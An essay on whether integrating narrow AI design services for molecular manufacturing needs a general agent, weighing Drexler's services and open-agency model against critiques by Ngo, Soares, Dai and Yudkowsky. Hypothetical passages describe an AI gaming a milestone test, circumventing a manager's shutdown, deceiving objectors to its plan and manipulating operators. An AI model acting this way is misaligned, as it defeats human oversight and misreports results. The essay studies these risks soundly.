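# Whether integrating narrow AI design services requires an agentic planner

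## Atomically precise manufacturing and the work of integrating its parts

Atomically precise manufacturing is a proposed way of making products by controlling the placement of their atoms or molecular building blocks. No working factory of this kind exists, and building one would take a long programme of molecular engineering. AI systems already do some of the design work well. For instance, they can predict the shape into which a protein will fold or propose a new protein with a wanted shape. It is harder to hand over the work of choosing which components to build first, making components from different designers fit together, and keeping the research on course for years. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this work requires a general AI agent with broad knowledge of the world. Some think it does, in which case a plan to get the technology without such an agent fails. Others think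 human managers and institutions can do the work using specialised AI tools.

Definitions of the technology differ in emphasis. The US Department of Energy's *DNA Strand Displacement-Driven DNA Origami Tools and Materials* requires every atom to be at its specified location relative to the others, with none missing, extra or of the wrong kind. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, the idea's best-known advocate, defines it by the process. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), he describes a technology that guides the motion of reactive molecules to build progressively larger components. The machine positions reactive molecules rather than picking up single atoms, and ordinary chemistry makes the bonds. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the field, also requires scale. It excludes carbon nanotubes, scanning tunnelling microscopes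 and DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into a designed shape), because none of them allows programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see. By that standard, today's techniques could at most form part of the technology.

### The incremental route

Drexler proposed in 1981 that the ability to design proteins would lead to molecular machines that could position reactive molecules, and through them to atomically precise manufacturing. Protein design proved very hard. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, he writes that some forty years of disappointing progress ended with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and with generative models that design new ones. Drexler is an advocate of the technology, and his claim concerns only one obstacle. He grants in the same article that a long chain of developments remains, including several more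 generations of materials and devices.

Drexler (2015) sketched the stages in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, a talk to a Department of Energy workshop. They start with the proteins, DNA structures and smaller synthetic molecules that chemists can make now, many of which assemble themselves in water. But in self-assembly the parts have to encode the final structure, so a complicated product needs complicated parts. A machine that controlled where each part goes would avoid this limit, since it could put the same simple block anywhere.

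Drexler's candidate for an early machine is a rigid box 50 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), built from designed proteins or DNA. Motors driven by light move a tool over a platform on which the product grows. The tool is a catalyst that activates chosen sites on the workpiece one at a time, until every site for one type of block is ready. Blocks of that type, about a nanometre wide, then drift in through the surrounding liquid and bind to the activated sites. The cycle repeats with another type of block. A gram of these devices would contain about 10<sup>15</sup> of them, so together they might make visible amounts of product. The design exists only on paper, and some of the performance figures on Drexler's slides have question marks beside them.

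Early machines would be soft, and softness limits them because heat makes everything at this scale jitter. The tool's position spreads around its target in a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = √(k<sub>B</sub>T / k<sub>s</sub>),

where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and k<sub>s</sub> the stiffness with which the machine holds the tool in place. With a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is about 0.13 nanometres. A neighbouring site one nanometre away then lies nearly eight standard deviations off, and the tool's probability density there is about 10<sup>13</sup> times lower than at the right site. Drexler's example of a target, with fewer than one failure in a million at the chosen site and fewer than one stray reaction in a million elsewhere, asks for a ratio above 10<sup>12</sup>.

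The next stage would use the products of these first machines to build better machines, with smaller building blocks, denser bonding and stiffer materials. The 2007 roadmap for the field also covered a route that starts from the sharp tips of scanning probe microscopes, which might complement the route through proteins and DNA.

### The design services

A narrow design service is an AI system that does one bounded kind of design work. The route through proteins and DNA would require at least five such services.

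| Service | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | The sequence of a protein, sometimes with the molecules it binds | Predicted positions of the atoms, with an estimate of confidence |
| Sequence design | A wanted shape or binding site | Sequences likely to fold into that shape |
| Synthesis planning | A target molecule and a list of available chemicals | A series of reactions leading from the chemicals to the target |
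| Molecular simulation | Atomic positions, a model of the forces, temperature and solvent | The motion of the atoms over time, from which engineers estimate stiffness or binding strength |
| Instrument control | An experimental protocol and live readings | Commands to the instrument and a record of the measurements |

Each request to such a service is a bounded task, with a fixed input, output, budget and end point. Instrument control fits this definition less neatly than the other four services because it acts on physical equipment, but it can still be bounded if a person sets the protocol and the service stops at the end of the run. Even with perfect answers from all five services, nobody would yet know whether a given component was worth making.

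### What integration involves

Integration is the work of making separately designed parts into one working system. The integrator may be a person, an office, an AI system or some mixture of these. The work divides into three jobs.

One part of the integrating work is choosing subgoals, the intermediate results that later ones depend on. Drexler's machine needs motors along three axes, so a motor that works along a single axis is a sensible earlier step. It could be made from DNA parts, which are easy to join because complementary strands pair up by known rules. Proteins offer a wider range of functions, but the surfaces where they meet have historically been harder to design. The motors could also run on electric fields or sound instead of light. Drexler lists many such alternatives and warns against needlessly difficult systems that do not lead towards the goal. A sequence design service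 can propose a protein for the motor once somebody asks for one, but the decision to ask depends on what the programme will need three or four steps later.

Component designs can also conflict. Suppose one team designs the frame of the box and another the motor, and each part reaches a stiffness of 0.4 newtons per metre, well above the 0.25 in Drexler's example. Frame and motor both lie on the mechanical path between tool and workpiece, so they behave like two springs joined end to end. Their stiffnesses combine as 1/k = 1/0.4 + 1/0.4, which gives 0.2. Each part passes its own test, but the machine fails because the ratio drops to about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup>, well short of 10<sup>12</sup>. A larger array of light-driven molecules would stiffen the motor but make the device bigger. A stiffer frame might need a material that nobody can yet assemble. Or the programme could space the building sites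 about 1.12 nanometres apart instead of 1, which restores the original margin but gives the user a coarser product. Somebody has to choose among these options, and the last one changes what the machine is for.

The remaining job is directing the research over years as results arrive. The proposed motors depend on azobenzene, a molecule that changes shape when it absorbs light. According to Drexler's slides, by 2013 chemists had moved the switching light from violet to red in one version of the molecule, and in another had cut the time it takes to relax from minutes to nanoseconds. A motor meant to take more than a thousand steps a second cannot work if its molecule takes minutes to relax. A manager who had rejected light-driven motors because of the slow relaxation would have had to notice the new papers, see that they affected that decision, and reconsider it. Because the two advances came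 in different molecules, the manager would also have had to judge whether one molecule could have both properties.

### Tools, agents and restricted knowledge

A tool AI returns information or designs and leaves decisions and actions to people. An agent keeps an objective over time, picks its own subgoals and acts to achieve the objective. The size of the job does not determine which of the two a system is. In *The Platform*, Drexler argues that a bounded task could produce even a plan spanning decades, with a model generating the plan and people comparing it with others and rejecting most of them. This seems right about writing a plan, but it leaves open who would revise the plan if a part, such as a motor, turned out not to work years into the project.

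The same idea underlies comprehensive AI services, the model that Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* as an alternative to a single general AI. In this model, many bounded services together cover all tasks, including developing new services. Agents can exist as one kind of product among others, but progress does not depend on them.

Domain-restricted AI limits what the system learns. Developers would deliberately confine it to science and engineering, without models of human beings or of itself. One version is STEM AI, among the proposals that Evan Hubinger compares in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings for signs that it is reasoning about anything else. By contrast, much other safety research tries to have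 AI systems learn what people value from what they say and do, as Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Thoughts on Human Models*. A system that has learned little about people should be further from being able to manipulate them. But the restriction makes human oversight harder, since a system that learns from its overseers' reactions also learns about the overseers. Nor does the restriction by itself make a system a tool, since an AI trained only on chemistry could still pursue a chemical objective for months.

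Advanced engineering without a general agent appeals to people who worry about what agents do in pursuit of their objectives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is dangerous, explained this worry in a 2018 conversation, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. Very different goals tend to favour the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, so a capable agent may take those steps even though nobody asked it to. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that once a system's abilities start to extend far beyond its training, the restraints that developers trained into it will fail to extend with them. He supports this expectation with an analogy to human evolution, which other researchers dispute.

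One response is to give a general AI limited jobs. In Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky gives reasons this might be safer than letting it direct itself: it can ask its users about ambiguous cases, the job has an end, and the system need not be as powerful as possible. Such a system is still a general intelligence. A set of narrow services under human direction would avoid the need for one, if it could do the job.

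Yudkowsky illustrates how hard a job he has in mind with the strawberry problem, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. He chose this task because it is clearly physically possible but would require the AI to invent new biotechnology. He thinks that getting an AI to do it without disaster involves nearly all the difficulty of making advanced AI safe.

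### Three questions in one

In the strawberry problem, and in much of the argument about integration, one AI does the whole job. This makes it easy to confuse three questions that can have different answers.

How broad an integrator's knowledge must be depends partly on which decisions it has to make. The stiffness conflict above required some knowledge of mechanics and chemistry. Deciding whether users will accept a coarser product requires knowledge of those users, and hiring chemists or persuading a funder requires still more knowledge of people.

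Whether the work needs agency is a separate question from how much knowledge it needs, because a system can have either without the other. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of machine translation, where wide knowledge of the world can improve the result but the system still only translates. Conversely, a program that tuned a single chemical reaction for weeks, choosing each experiment itself to raise the yield, would have an objective and subgoals but almost no knowledge.

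People have broad knowledge and can hold an objective for years, so even if integration needs both, anyone who thinks an AI must supply them has to explain why a laboratory director with good software would not be enough. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a critique of Drexler's model, argues for both requirements and gives a separate reason to expect an AI in the role. Ngo writes that combining many modules to do well at new tasks will require a broad understanding of the world. An AI that oversees the modules would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes, meaning runs without a fixed end, to carry out and monitor complex plans. He expects an AI to hold that position for reasons of efficiency, since there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice.

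## The argument that integration needs a general agent

Ngo's two requirements, a broad understanding of the world and runs without a fixed end, are only part of the case against relying on narrow services. Other critics of tool AI have supplied further steps, mostly while arguing about AI in general rather than about molecules. Applied to atomically precise manufacturing, the combined argument runs as follows:

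1. Integrating many molecular components does not split into separate subtasks that people can specify in advance.
2. Combining components for a purpose that nobody has tried before takes a broad understanding of the world.
3. The work lasts for years and meets obstacles that nobody foresaw, so the integrator has to keep revising the plan while holding on to the same end.
4. Anything that does this reliably behaves as though it wants the end.
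5. Asking an AI only for plans does not avoid the problem, because a search strong enough to find a working plan is already dangerous, and connecting the planner to something that carries out its plans is easy.
6. People cannot do the integrator's job well enough or fast enough, even with good software.

Therefore the integrator must be a general AI agent, or a planner one short step from becoming one, and a plan to get the technology without such a system fails.

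Of the claims on the list, only the claim that people cannot do the job is a reason to give the role to an AI rather than a person. Ngo bases that claim on his prediction about efficiency, so someone who doubts the prediction could accept all the other claims and still choose a human director.

### A building block that fails in year three

Suppose a programme tries to build the box-shaped machine that Drexler sketched. In the first year its managers choose a building block with an electrically charged surface, because the charge keeps the blocks apart in water. One team then spends two years on a catalyst that activates sites for that block, and another builds the frame from folded DNA. In year three the programme tests the parts together for the first time. Folded DNA usually needs magnesium salts to hold its shape, but the salt weakens the repulsion between the blocks, so they clump together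 before they reach the workpiece.

Dilution looks like an easy remedy. With a tenth as many blocks in the liquid, each block meets another about a tenth as often. But each activated site also waits about ten times as long for a block to arrive. If a block meets other blocks at a rate *ac*, and blocks reach a site at a rate *bc*, where *c* is their concentration, then the number of meetings per block during one wait is roughly

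*ac* × 1/(*bc*) = *a*/*b*.

The concentration cancels out, so dilution slows the machine down without curing the clumping.

The other options all interfere with finished work. A new coating on the block might prevent clumping, but the catalyst might not work with the coated block. With less magnesium, the DNA frame might fall apart. A protein frame could do without the magnesium, but the work on the DNA frame would be wasted. A different block would need a new catalyst.

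### Work that does not split into parts

Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide is writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* itself. While he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and changed as he went along. He does not see how one service could hold that understanding and pass it to a separate service for writing essays. The failed block presents a similar difficulty. Whether to change the coating, the salt or the frame depends on how each change would affect the others, and the team that designed the catalyst never had a reason to think about magnesium.

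Ngo accepts that an AI system can have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify or even understand what each part does. Machine learning researchers have often got better results by training a whole system on the final task than by choosing the intermediate steps themselves. Ngo expects the same to hold for harder tasks, because people do not know how the best thinking is organised. In Drexler's model, however, each service must perform a known task. Without that condition, Ngo remarks, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

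Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's model and replied to Ngo, agreed that the dispute depends on whether tasks decompose. According to Shah's summary of Drexler, most complex tasks contain several subtasks that interact little, so dividing them among services makes the work more efficient. Shah is closer to Ngo on this point. He expects structured systems to arrive first, since they need less computing power, and then be gradually replaced by systems trained as a whole. But he also thinks it is reasonable to expect the replacements to specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans.

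Another commenter on the summary suggested a compromise in which services stay separate but learn from one another's errors. For instance, a service that designs catalysts could send its mistakes back to the service that predicts structures, so that the predictions improve in the ways that matter for catalysts. Shah thought this was possible, but that it would make what the services pass to one another harder for people to read.

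If Shah is right, a task can be impossible to divide and still not need an agent. An AI trained as a single system to design the block, catalyst and frame together might have no internal boundaries for an engineer to inspect, but still return its design and stop. It would not need to know anything outside chemistry and mechanics. Ngo's point about decomposition therefore supports a need for broad knowledge or agency only if the part of the task that can't be divided also involves knowing about people or acting over a long period.

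In year three, the diagnosis is the main part that is hard to divide into separate tasks. Somebody has to connect the clumping with a salt that another team added for its own reasons. After that, a design service could take the bounded request to "find a coating that prevents clumping at this magnesium concentration and leaves the catalyst able to work."

### Broad understanding, and Ngo's dilemma

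The premise about broad understanding directly concerns what the integrator must know. It has to know something about salts, folded DNA, surface charge and catalysts to diagnose the failure. To choose a remedy, it also needs to know roughly how long each team would take to redo its work, whether a supplier can make a new block, and how the funder would react to a two-year delay.

Shah replied to Ngo that broad understanding is compatible with services, citing Drexler's example of translation. In the molecular programme, a service could have all the knowledge described above, answer "which remedy is best?" and then stop. The need for broad knowledge therefore doesn't settle whether integration requires an agent.

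Ngo has another reason to expect the knowledge to collect in one system. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services turned out to need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient, especially if the merged system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people can, without retraining. He argues that such a system would no longer be a service but the kind of general AI that people usually worry about. In the clumping problem, the coating, catalyst and frame services would all need a model of how molecules behave in salty water. That is a reason for them to share a model of chemistry, but it justifies a system that can learn any task only on the additional assumption that the programme keeps producing new kinds of task faster than its developers can train services for them.

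Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

In year three of the programme, a weak service might predict only whether two blocks will stick together and leave the rest to the managers. A strong one might take in all the programme's records and return compatible new designs for every part. The managers would then have little left to integrate, but they would find it hard to check why the service had chosen those designs or whether it had served some aim other than theirs.

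The dilemma is strongest for someone who needs to finish before a rival. Its second half compares the performance of combined services with that of unified agents, and combined services could perform worse and still work. A programme that took thirty years with weak services instead of ten with an agent would have failed only if the delay mattered, for example because a rival had built the agent in the meantime.

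### Holding on to an end despite obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares describes the kind of trouble that the clumping blocks cause. A long project in the real world keeps running into obstacles that its planners did not foresee. To finish it, whoever runs it has to notice and understand each obstacle, find a way round it and return to the same target. If the programme changed its aim after every setback, it would rarely achieve the original one.

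Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has twenty steps and each works as planned nine times in ten. A team that can only follow the original plan succeeds with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. If the team can work around four failures in every five, each step succeeds with probability 0.98, and the programme succeeds with probability 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67 per cent. The ratio between the two probabilities grows with every added step. The calculation is the same whether a person or an AI finds the workarounds.

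Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense". An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is going on inside it. In his example, people might begin to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already shows some of this behaviour, since it reaches checkmate whatever moves its opponent makes. Soares regards the link between such wanting and success at long tasks as almost a tautology, though both come in degrees.

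He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target an AI holds on to need not be the one its developers trained it to reach. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. An AI trained to run molecular programmes might likewise end up pursuing something that only accompanied success in training, such as passing milestone tests. When the blocks clumped, it might get round the obstacle by changing the test so that clumped blocks passed, and a manager who tried to shut it down would be another obstacle to get round.

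The argument's step about reorienting after setbacks most directly supports the need for agency. It also gives some support to the need for broad knowledge, since an integrator cannot get round an obstacle it does not understand. But Soares's behaviourist definition of wanting also fits organisations. A laboratory that gets past the clumping, and past many later failures, wants its machine in this sense even if none of its AIs do. The director asks one service what caused the clumping and another for a new coating. Each service answers and stops, and the director carries the target from one request to the next. A later reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* listed three ways to avoid the danger, including keeping humans in the loop and having an AI that wants the outcome but wants more strongly to act with integrity.

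In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense but thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) offers some early evidence on a related point, whether traits such as persistence and adaptability come before good performance on long tasks. The researchers built simple tests of these traits and compared AI agents' scores on them with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems from real projects. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95. The researchers call their results preliminary, and better AI systems tend to do better on most tests, which would produce a high correlation by itself. Repairing software is also a bounded task, so an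 agent that adapts well within it need not keep any target afterwards.

Ngo expects an AI to oversee the services, and if that AI had a goal of its own, it could use all of them to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer itself out of bounded services, and Shah confirmed that this is the argument he would make. In the molecular programme, the overseer might be a monthly review. One service would compare the latest results with the plan, another would list possible changes, and a third would estimate their costs. Each would stop after delivering its report.

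Shah grants that services that acquired long-term goals would be dangerous, though people could still monitor which other services they called on and limit the information they received. Ngo still doubts whether an overseer built from bounded services could compete with one trained as a single system. Neither had measurements of how much less competitive the divided overseer would be.

### Planning without acting

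Drexler argues that an AI can write a long plan as a bounded task. If he is right, the programme could ask an AI for a recovery plan after the blocks clumped, and people could decide whether to follow it.

Wei Dai, who has written on AI safety, questioned how stable such an arrangement would be. In the discussion below Shah's summary of Drexler, he asked why someone could not connect a plan maker to a plan executer and give the executer internet access so it could call on other services. In the molecular programme, the executer might be little more than a script that sends each line of the plan to a synthesis planner, an instrument or a chemical supplier, and returns the results to the plan maker. Drexler had argued that a general agent would be more complex than a collection of services because somebody would have to integrate all its abilities. Dai could not see what would add that complexity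 once a planning service existed.

Shah answered that Drexler would probably not count the result as the kind of agent he argues against. Nobody would have trained the whole assembly to pursue one long-term goal, and its aim would depend on the user's request. People could also read the plans or check them against a model of what humans approve of. Shah conceded that this does not clearly solve any major problem.

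The two had already disagreed over a harder case, a request for a plan to cure cancer. Dai saw no reason why limiting the planner's time and resources would stop it from returning a plan that caused human extinction and deceived anyone who might object. A person reading the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining a hurried developer who had adapted the planner to send its plans straight to machines. Shah replied that the harmful intermediate steps would then be part of the plan, not part of the service that wrote it. He felt this would make them easier to deal with, although he could not fully explain why.

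Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software and would want people to break it into narrower tasks. After rereading Drexler, he revised this somewhat, saying that senior decision-makers would have a service able to plan for dangerously broad goals and would probably restrict access to it.

Dai's question is a good reason to worry about who has access to a planner. It does not support the claim that integration requires broad knowledge or agency, because it starts from a system that already produces plans without them. People decide what to do with those plans, and someone would still have to want to remove those people from the process.

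Yudkowsky thinks much of the danger exists before anyone connects the planner to an executer. In September 2021, he and Ngo discussed a planner that people would ask only about hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be noticeably safer than an agent, but still expected it to be dangerous. In his view, if somebody described the actual world to it as the hypothetical one, it would become the system people feared, without any internal change.

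Yudkowsky's reason was that planning is a search through possible courses of events for one that reaches the goal. The search does not naturally separate steps that manipulate chemicals from steps that influence the chemists, since both are causes with effects. He compared the planner to a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but it is just as dangerous to anyone nearby. He also did not think it would matter whether an AI sent DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retyped them into an email.

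Ngo suggested that training might lead a planner to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem itself and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. When Ngo proposed a planner that gives only a short, high-level description, Yudkowsky said that the danger comes from how hard the system has to work to come up with the plan. He considered a one-line program that prints an instruction to save the world quite safe because it does none of that work.

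By that standard, the decision in year three does not look especially dangerous. People can list the coating, the salt, the frame and the replacement block themselves, and can check an AI's ranking of them by experiment. It would take a far stronger search to find a complete route from today's proteins to working factories that was better than any people could devise. Yudkowsky had something closer to that in mind. He was discussing nanotechnology powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and he thought designing it would take an AI noticeably better than humans at the task. His argument therefore counts against a programme that needs superhuman plans, but has much less force against a slow programme made up of decisions people can follow.

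Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed how specialised a designer of nanosystems could be. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might design them without becoming superhuman at understanding and manipulating people, but "not by default". Hard problems contain many subproblems, and he expected training to find one set of general methods for all of them before it found a separate method for each. He compared this to training an AI to drive red cars, which would leave it able to drive blue ones too. If he is right, training a very capable designer would probably also produce broad ability, but this doesn't show that the design work requires it.

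Ngo then asked what separates protein folding from designing nanotechnology, such as a system that could assemble itself into a computer. Yudkowsky thought the question might be decisive. He said that if the path from proteins to nanofactories posed no problems different in kind from folding, people might safely use a successor to AlphaFold for it. He did not believe this, but he admitted he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2 would succeed with less general intelligence than a human has.

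*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), written later that month, starts from the claim that AIs had solved several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people expected. This is only limited evidence against Ngo's 2019 premise that combining modules for new tasks needs broad understanding, because challenges such as chess already had a settled definition of success. Predicting whether two blocks will stick together at a given salt concentration has one too, but deciding whether to abandon two years of work on a catalyst does not.

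## The argument that people and institutions can do the planning

Drexler would have people make decisions such as whether to abandon two years of work on a catalyst, with help from AI. In his account, AI systems would draft and criticise the plans and carry out most of the work, possibly far better than people could. But no single system would hold the goal, make the plan and act on it.

Near the end of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler concedes to his critics that a full set of services, covering engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning, would amount to general artificial intelligence. He denies only that general intelligence has to take the form of one agent. So his reply mainly disputes the claim that integration needs an AI agent, rather than the claim that it needs broad knowledge.

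### From a request to a design

Drexler's most detailed example is an AI system for engineering design. To be useful, it would have to discuss what people want to build, explore possible designs, predict how they would perform and explain its proposals. He admits that this combination of world knowledge, planning and the ability to talk to people resembles the usual description of a dangerous agent. He then divides the work into stages, none of which looks much like an agent. The last column of the table reflects his principle that finding out what people want is part of designing.

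| Stage | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational interface | Turns speech, sketches and references to older designs into an informal description | What they want, and whether the description captures it |
| Formal specification | Turns the description into objectives and constraints that software can test, and a general approach | Which requirements can give way if the design cannot meet them all |
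| Generate-and-test core | Produces candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification | Nothing during the search; afterwards they compare the best candidates |
| Shared library | Stores designs in a general form so that later projects can reuse them | Which stored designs they trust |
| Screening before use | Checks the finished design and compares it with its competitors | Whether to build it |

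A decision about the whole programme can go unnoticed in the second stage. Suppose the managers of the box-shaped machine ask for one that almost never puts a block in the wrong place, and the software translates this into a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre at the tool. The frame and motor behave like two springs joined end to end, so the specification has to divide the requirement between them. It could give each a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per metre, or give the frame 1.0 and the motor about 0.33, because 1/1.0 + 1/0.33 comes to about 4, the same as 1/0.5 + 1/0.5. The second division makes the motor team's job easier and the frame team's job harder. An AI can list the possible divisions and estimate the cost of each, but a manager who signs the specification without noticing the division has left a programme decision to the software.

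Drexler argues that a single capable system would have to do the same work as these stages internally, where nobody could see it, and that human engineers already organise design this way. This is a good reason to think the stages are real subtasks rather than an artificial division, as critics might claim. But it doesn't answer Ngo's objection that a system trained on the whole task might find better ways to divide it than people know how to specify.

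Drexler also expects the development process to keep the components on task, because developers select components for performance and anything a component does outside its task wastes computing power. That seems right for activity that only wastes resources. But selection would favour unwanted behaviour that raised the score, such as a search finding frames that seemed stiff only because of an error in the simulator. The screening stage would have to catch those frames.

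### Coordination as a specialised job

Ngo argued that combining modules for new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. Drexler takes almost the opposite view of coordination. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately, because each subject depends little on the others. A company that runs a chemical plant needs all four and someone to manage them together, but Drexler writes that this management overlaps only to a limited extent with the specialists' knowledge. By June 2025, he was writing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even the generalist's role is a specialised one.

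Drexler also points to a translation system from 2017. Its developers trained it on the whole task, but it contained thousands of small networks and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The small networks began with the same structure and came to specialise in different features of language. This is evidence that specialisation helps even on a task that looks indivisible. However, the divisions arose during training and Drexler calls them peculiar, so the example is better evidence for specialisation than for services whose jobs people specify and understand.

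Drexler does not measure how much a manager's knowledge overlaps with the specialists'. In an ordinary month of the molecular programme, the overlap might be small, since a manager can compare budgets and delivery dates without knowing how the catalyst works. But diagnosing the clumped blocks required knowing some of the specialists' chemistry.

Drexler says more about management when he discusses biomedical research. In an early draft of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer and listed things it might do, including stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody would sensibly develop cancer research as a single task. It includes developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biology, managing projects and allocating resources. Physicians, patients, regulators and legislatures also have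 roles in it.

Drexler expects AI to automate the managerial tasks too, but he treats human oversight as part of the work. Investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use all need it, and laws and institutional rules typically require it. AI could help by describing how a research proposal would affect people and identifying the decisions most likely to worry them. The molecular programme would start with fewer such rules, because no medical regulator has to approve a change of building block. Its funders would therefore have to write most of the oversight into their own contracts.

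Any fixed set of services will have trouble with new kinds of task, so Drexler proposes a way to add services as they are needed. He pictures every possible task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers some region. Software would describe tasks and services by long lists of numbers and send each task to the nearest suitable service. When a task fell in a gap between tiles, a slower service that uses more resources would develop a new service to fill the gap. The matching could be fast, because a search method available when he wrote could find near neighbours among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds.

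In the molecular programme, this might produce a new service for designing coatings that work in magnesium solution. But the system can only match a task after somebody has described it, so somebody would still have to make the year-three diagnosis first.

### Open agencies

After large language models arrived, Drexler restated his position as the open agency model. An agency here is an organisation, like a government agency, and it is open because its parts exchange plans that others can read. People give several generative models a goal and compare the resulting plans with help from separate critics. AI agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results and suggest revisions. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be best for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions come quickly. He recommends the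 open agency for long jobs that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

He adds that the open agency model defines roles, not the systems that fill them, and that large models of any ability could fill any or all of these roles. An open agency could therefore run entirely on copies of one very general AI. This makes the proposal more realistic now that single AI models can write software, discuss chemistry and draft budgets. It also means that the open agency is not evidence that narrow knowledge is enough for integration.

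In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, Drexler assigns the roles more firmly. Competing AI models propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised agents carry out the chosen plans, and monitoring systems check budgets and milestones and report to people. He thinks that because any sensible plan includes a plan for revising it, corrigibility (accepting correction from outside) is part of this structure and not a separate problem to solve.

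*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his January 2026 summary, compares this with how institutions already handle ambitious projects. Authority, delegation and review keep the work on course, although no one understands all of it and no unified agent controls it. He claims the same pattern would still work if every role had superintelligent abilities.

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. One person usually has all four, but different parties can supply them. When a patient is in a coma, the patient's wishes provide the goals and a doctor provides the rest. A management consultant studies a client's business and recommends a plan, while the client sets the goals and carries out the plan. An employee who builds a website to a brief solves many small problems without knowing why the firm wanted the site. Decomposing agency means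 deliberately building AI systems with these divisions, along with the procedures and software that carry information between the parts.

In the molecular programme, the funder and director could hold the goals, monitoring services could supply much of the understanding, planning models could write the plans, and laboratories and their instruments could act on them. People can plan for a goal they do not hold, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But developers may not be able to train a very strong planner without also giving it aims of its own, and dividing the roles on paper would not prevent that.

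### Giving up on the building block

An open agency would respond to the failure in year three with another round of design. *The Platform* describes a similar stage, adaptation, in which people learn from experience what is wrong with a system, then explore the options again and choose again. The following case uses invented figures to show how one round might go.

The programme has a written mandate from its funder to demonstrate a machine that places two types of block with fewer than one error in a million. The programme has 30 months and £12 million left. A monitoring service reports that the first joint test has failed because the blocks clumped. The long-term objective is in the mandate, so the service needs only the milestone for that test.

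The director sends the mandate, the test results and the remaining budget to several planning models. One proposes a new coating for the block, which would take nine months and cost £3 million. Another proposes replacing the charged block with an uncharged one and using a new catalyst, which would take 20 months and cost £6 million. During each run, the long-term objective appears as text in the planner's prompt. When the run ends, the planner keeps neither the objective nor the plan.

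Other models and an outside chemist then look for faults in the proposals, without knowing which planner wrote each one. They give the new coating a 25 per cent chance of success, because it would probably cover the part of the block that the catalyst has to reach. They give the uncharged block 60 per cent. They also note that the programme could try the coating first and still have time for the uncharged block, but with only one month to spare. The critics have a copy of the objective so that they can tell which faults matter, but their job is to find faults, not to get the machine built.

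The director and the funder's board now decide to abandon the charged block, because earlier phases ran several months late and one month of slack looks too risky to them. They record their reasons and the result that would make them reconsider. At this step the objective is in these people's minds as well as in the mandate, and only they may change it, for instance by accepting a machine with a coarser spacing.

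The board releases only the part of the £6 million needed for a six-month phase to make the uncharged block and test it in magnesium solution, before anyone starts on the new catalyst. The services that plan the synthesis and run the instruments receive bounded tasks, and their funding stops when the phase ends. None of them needs the long-term objective. If the director leaves in year four, a successor can find the objective in the mandate and learn from the record why the programme gave up the charged block.

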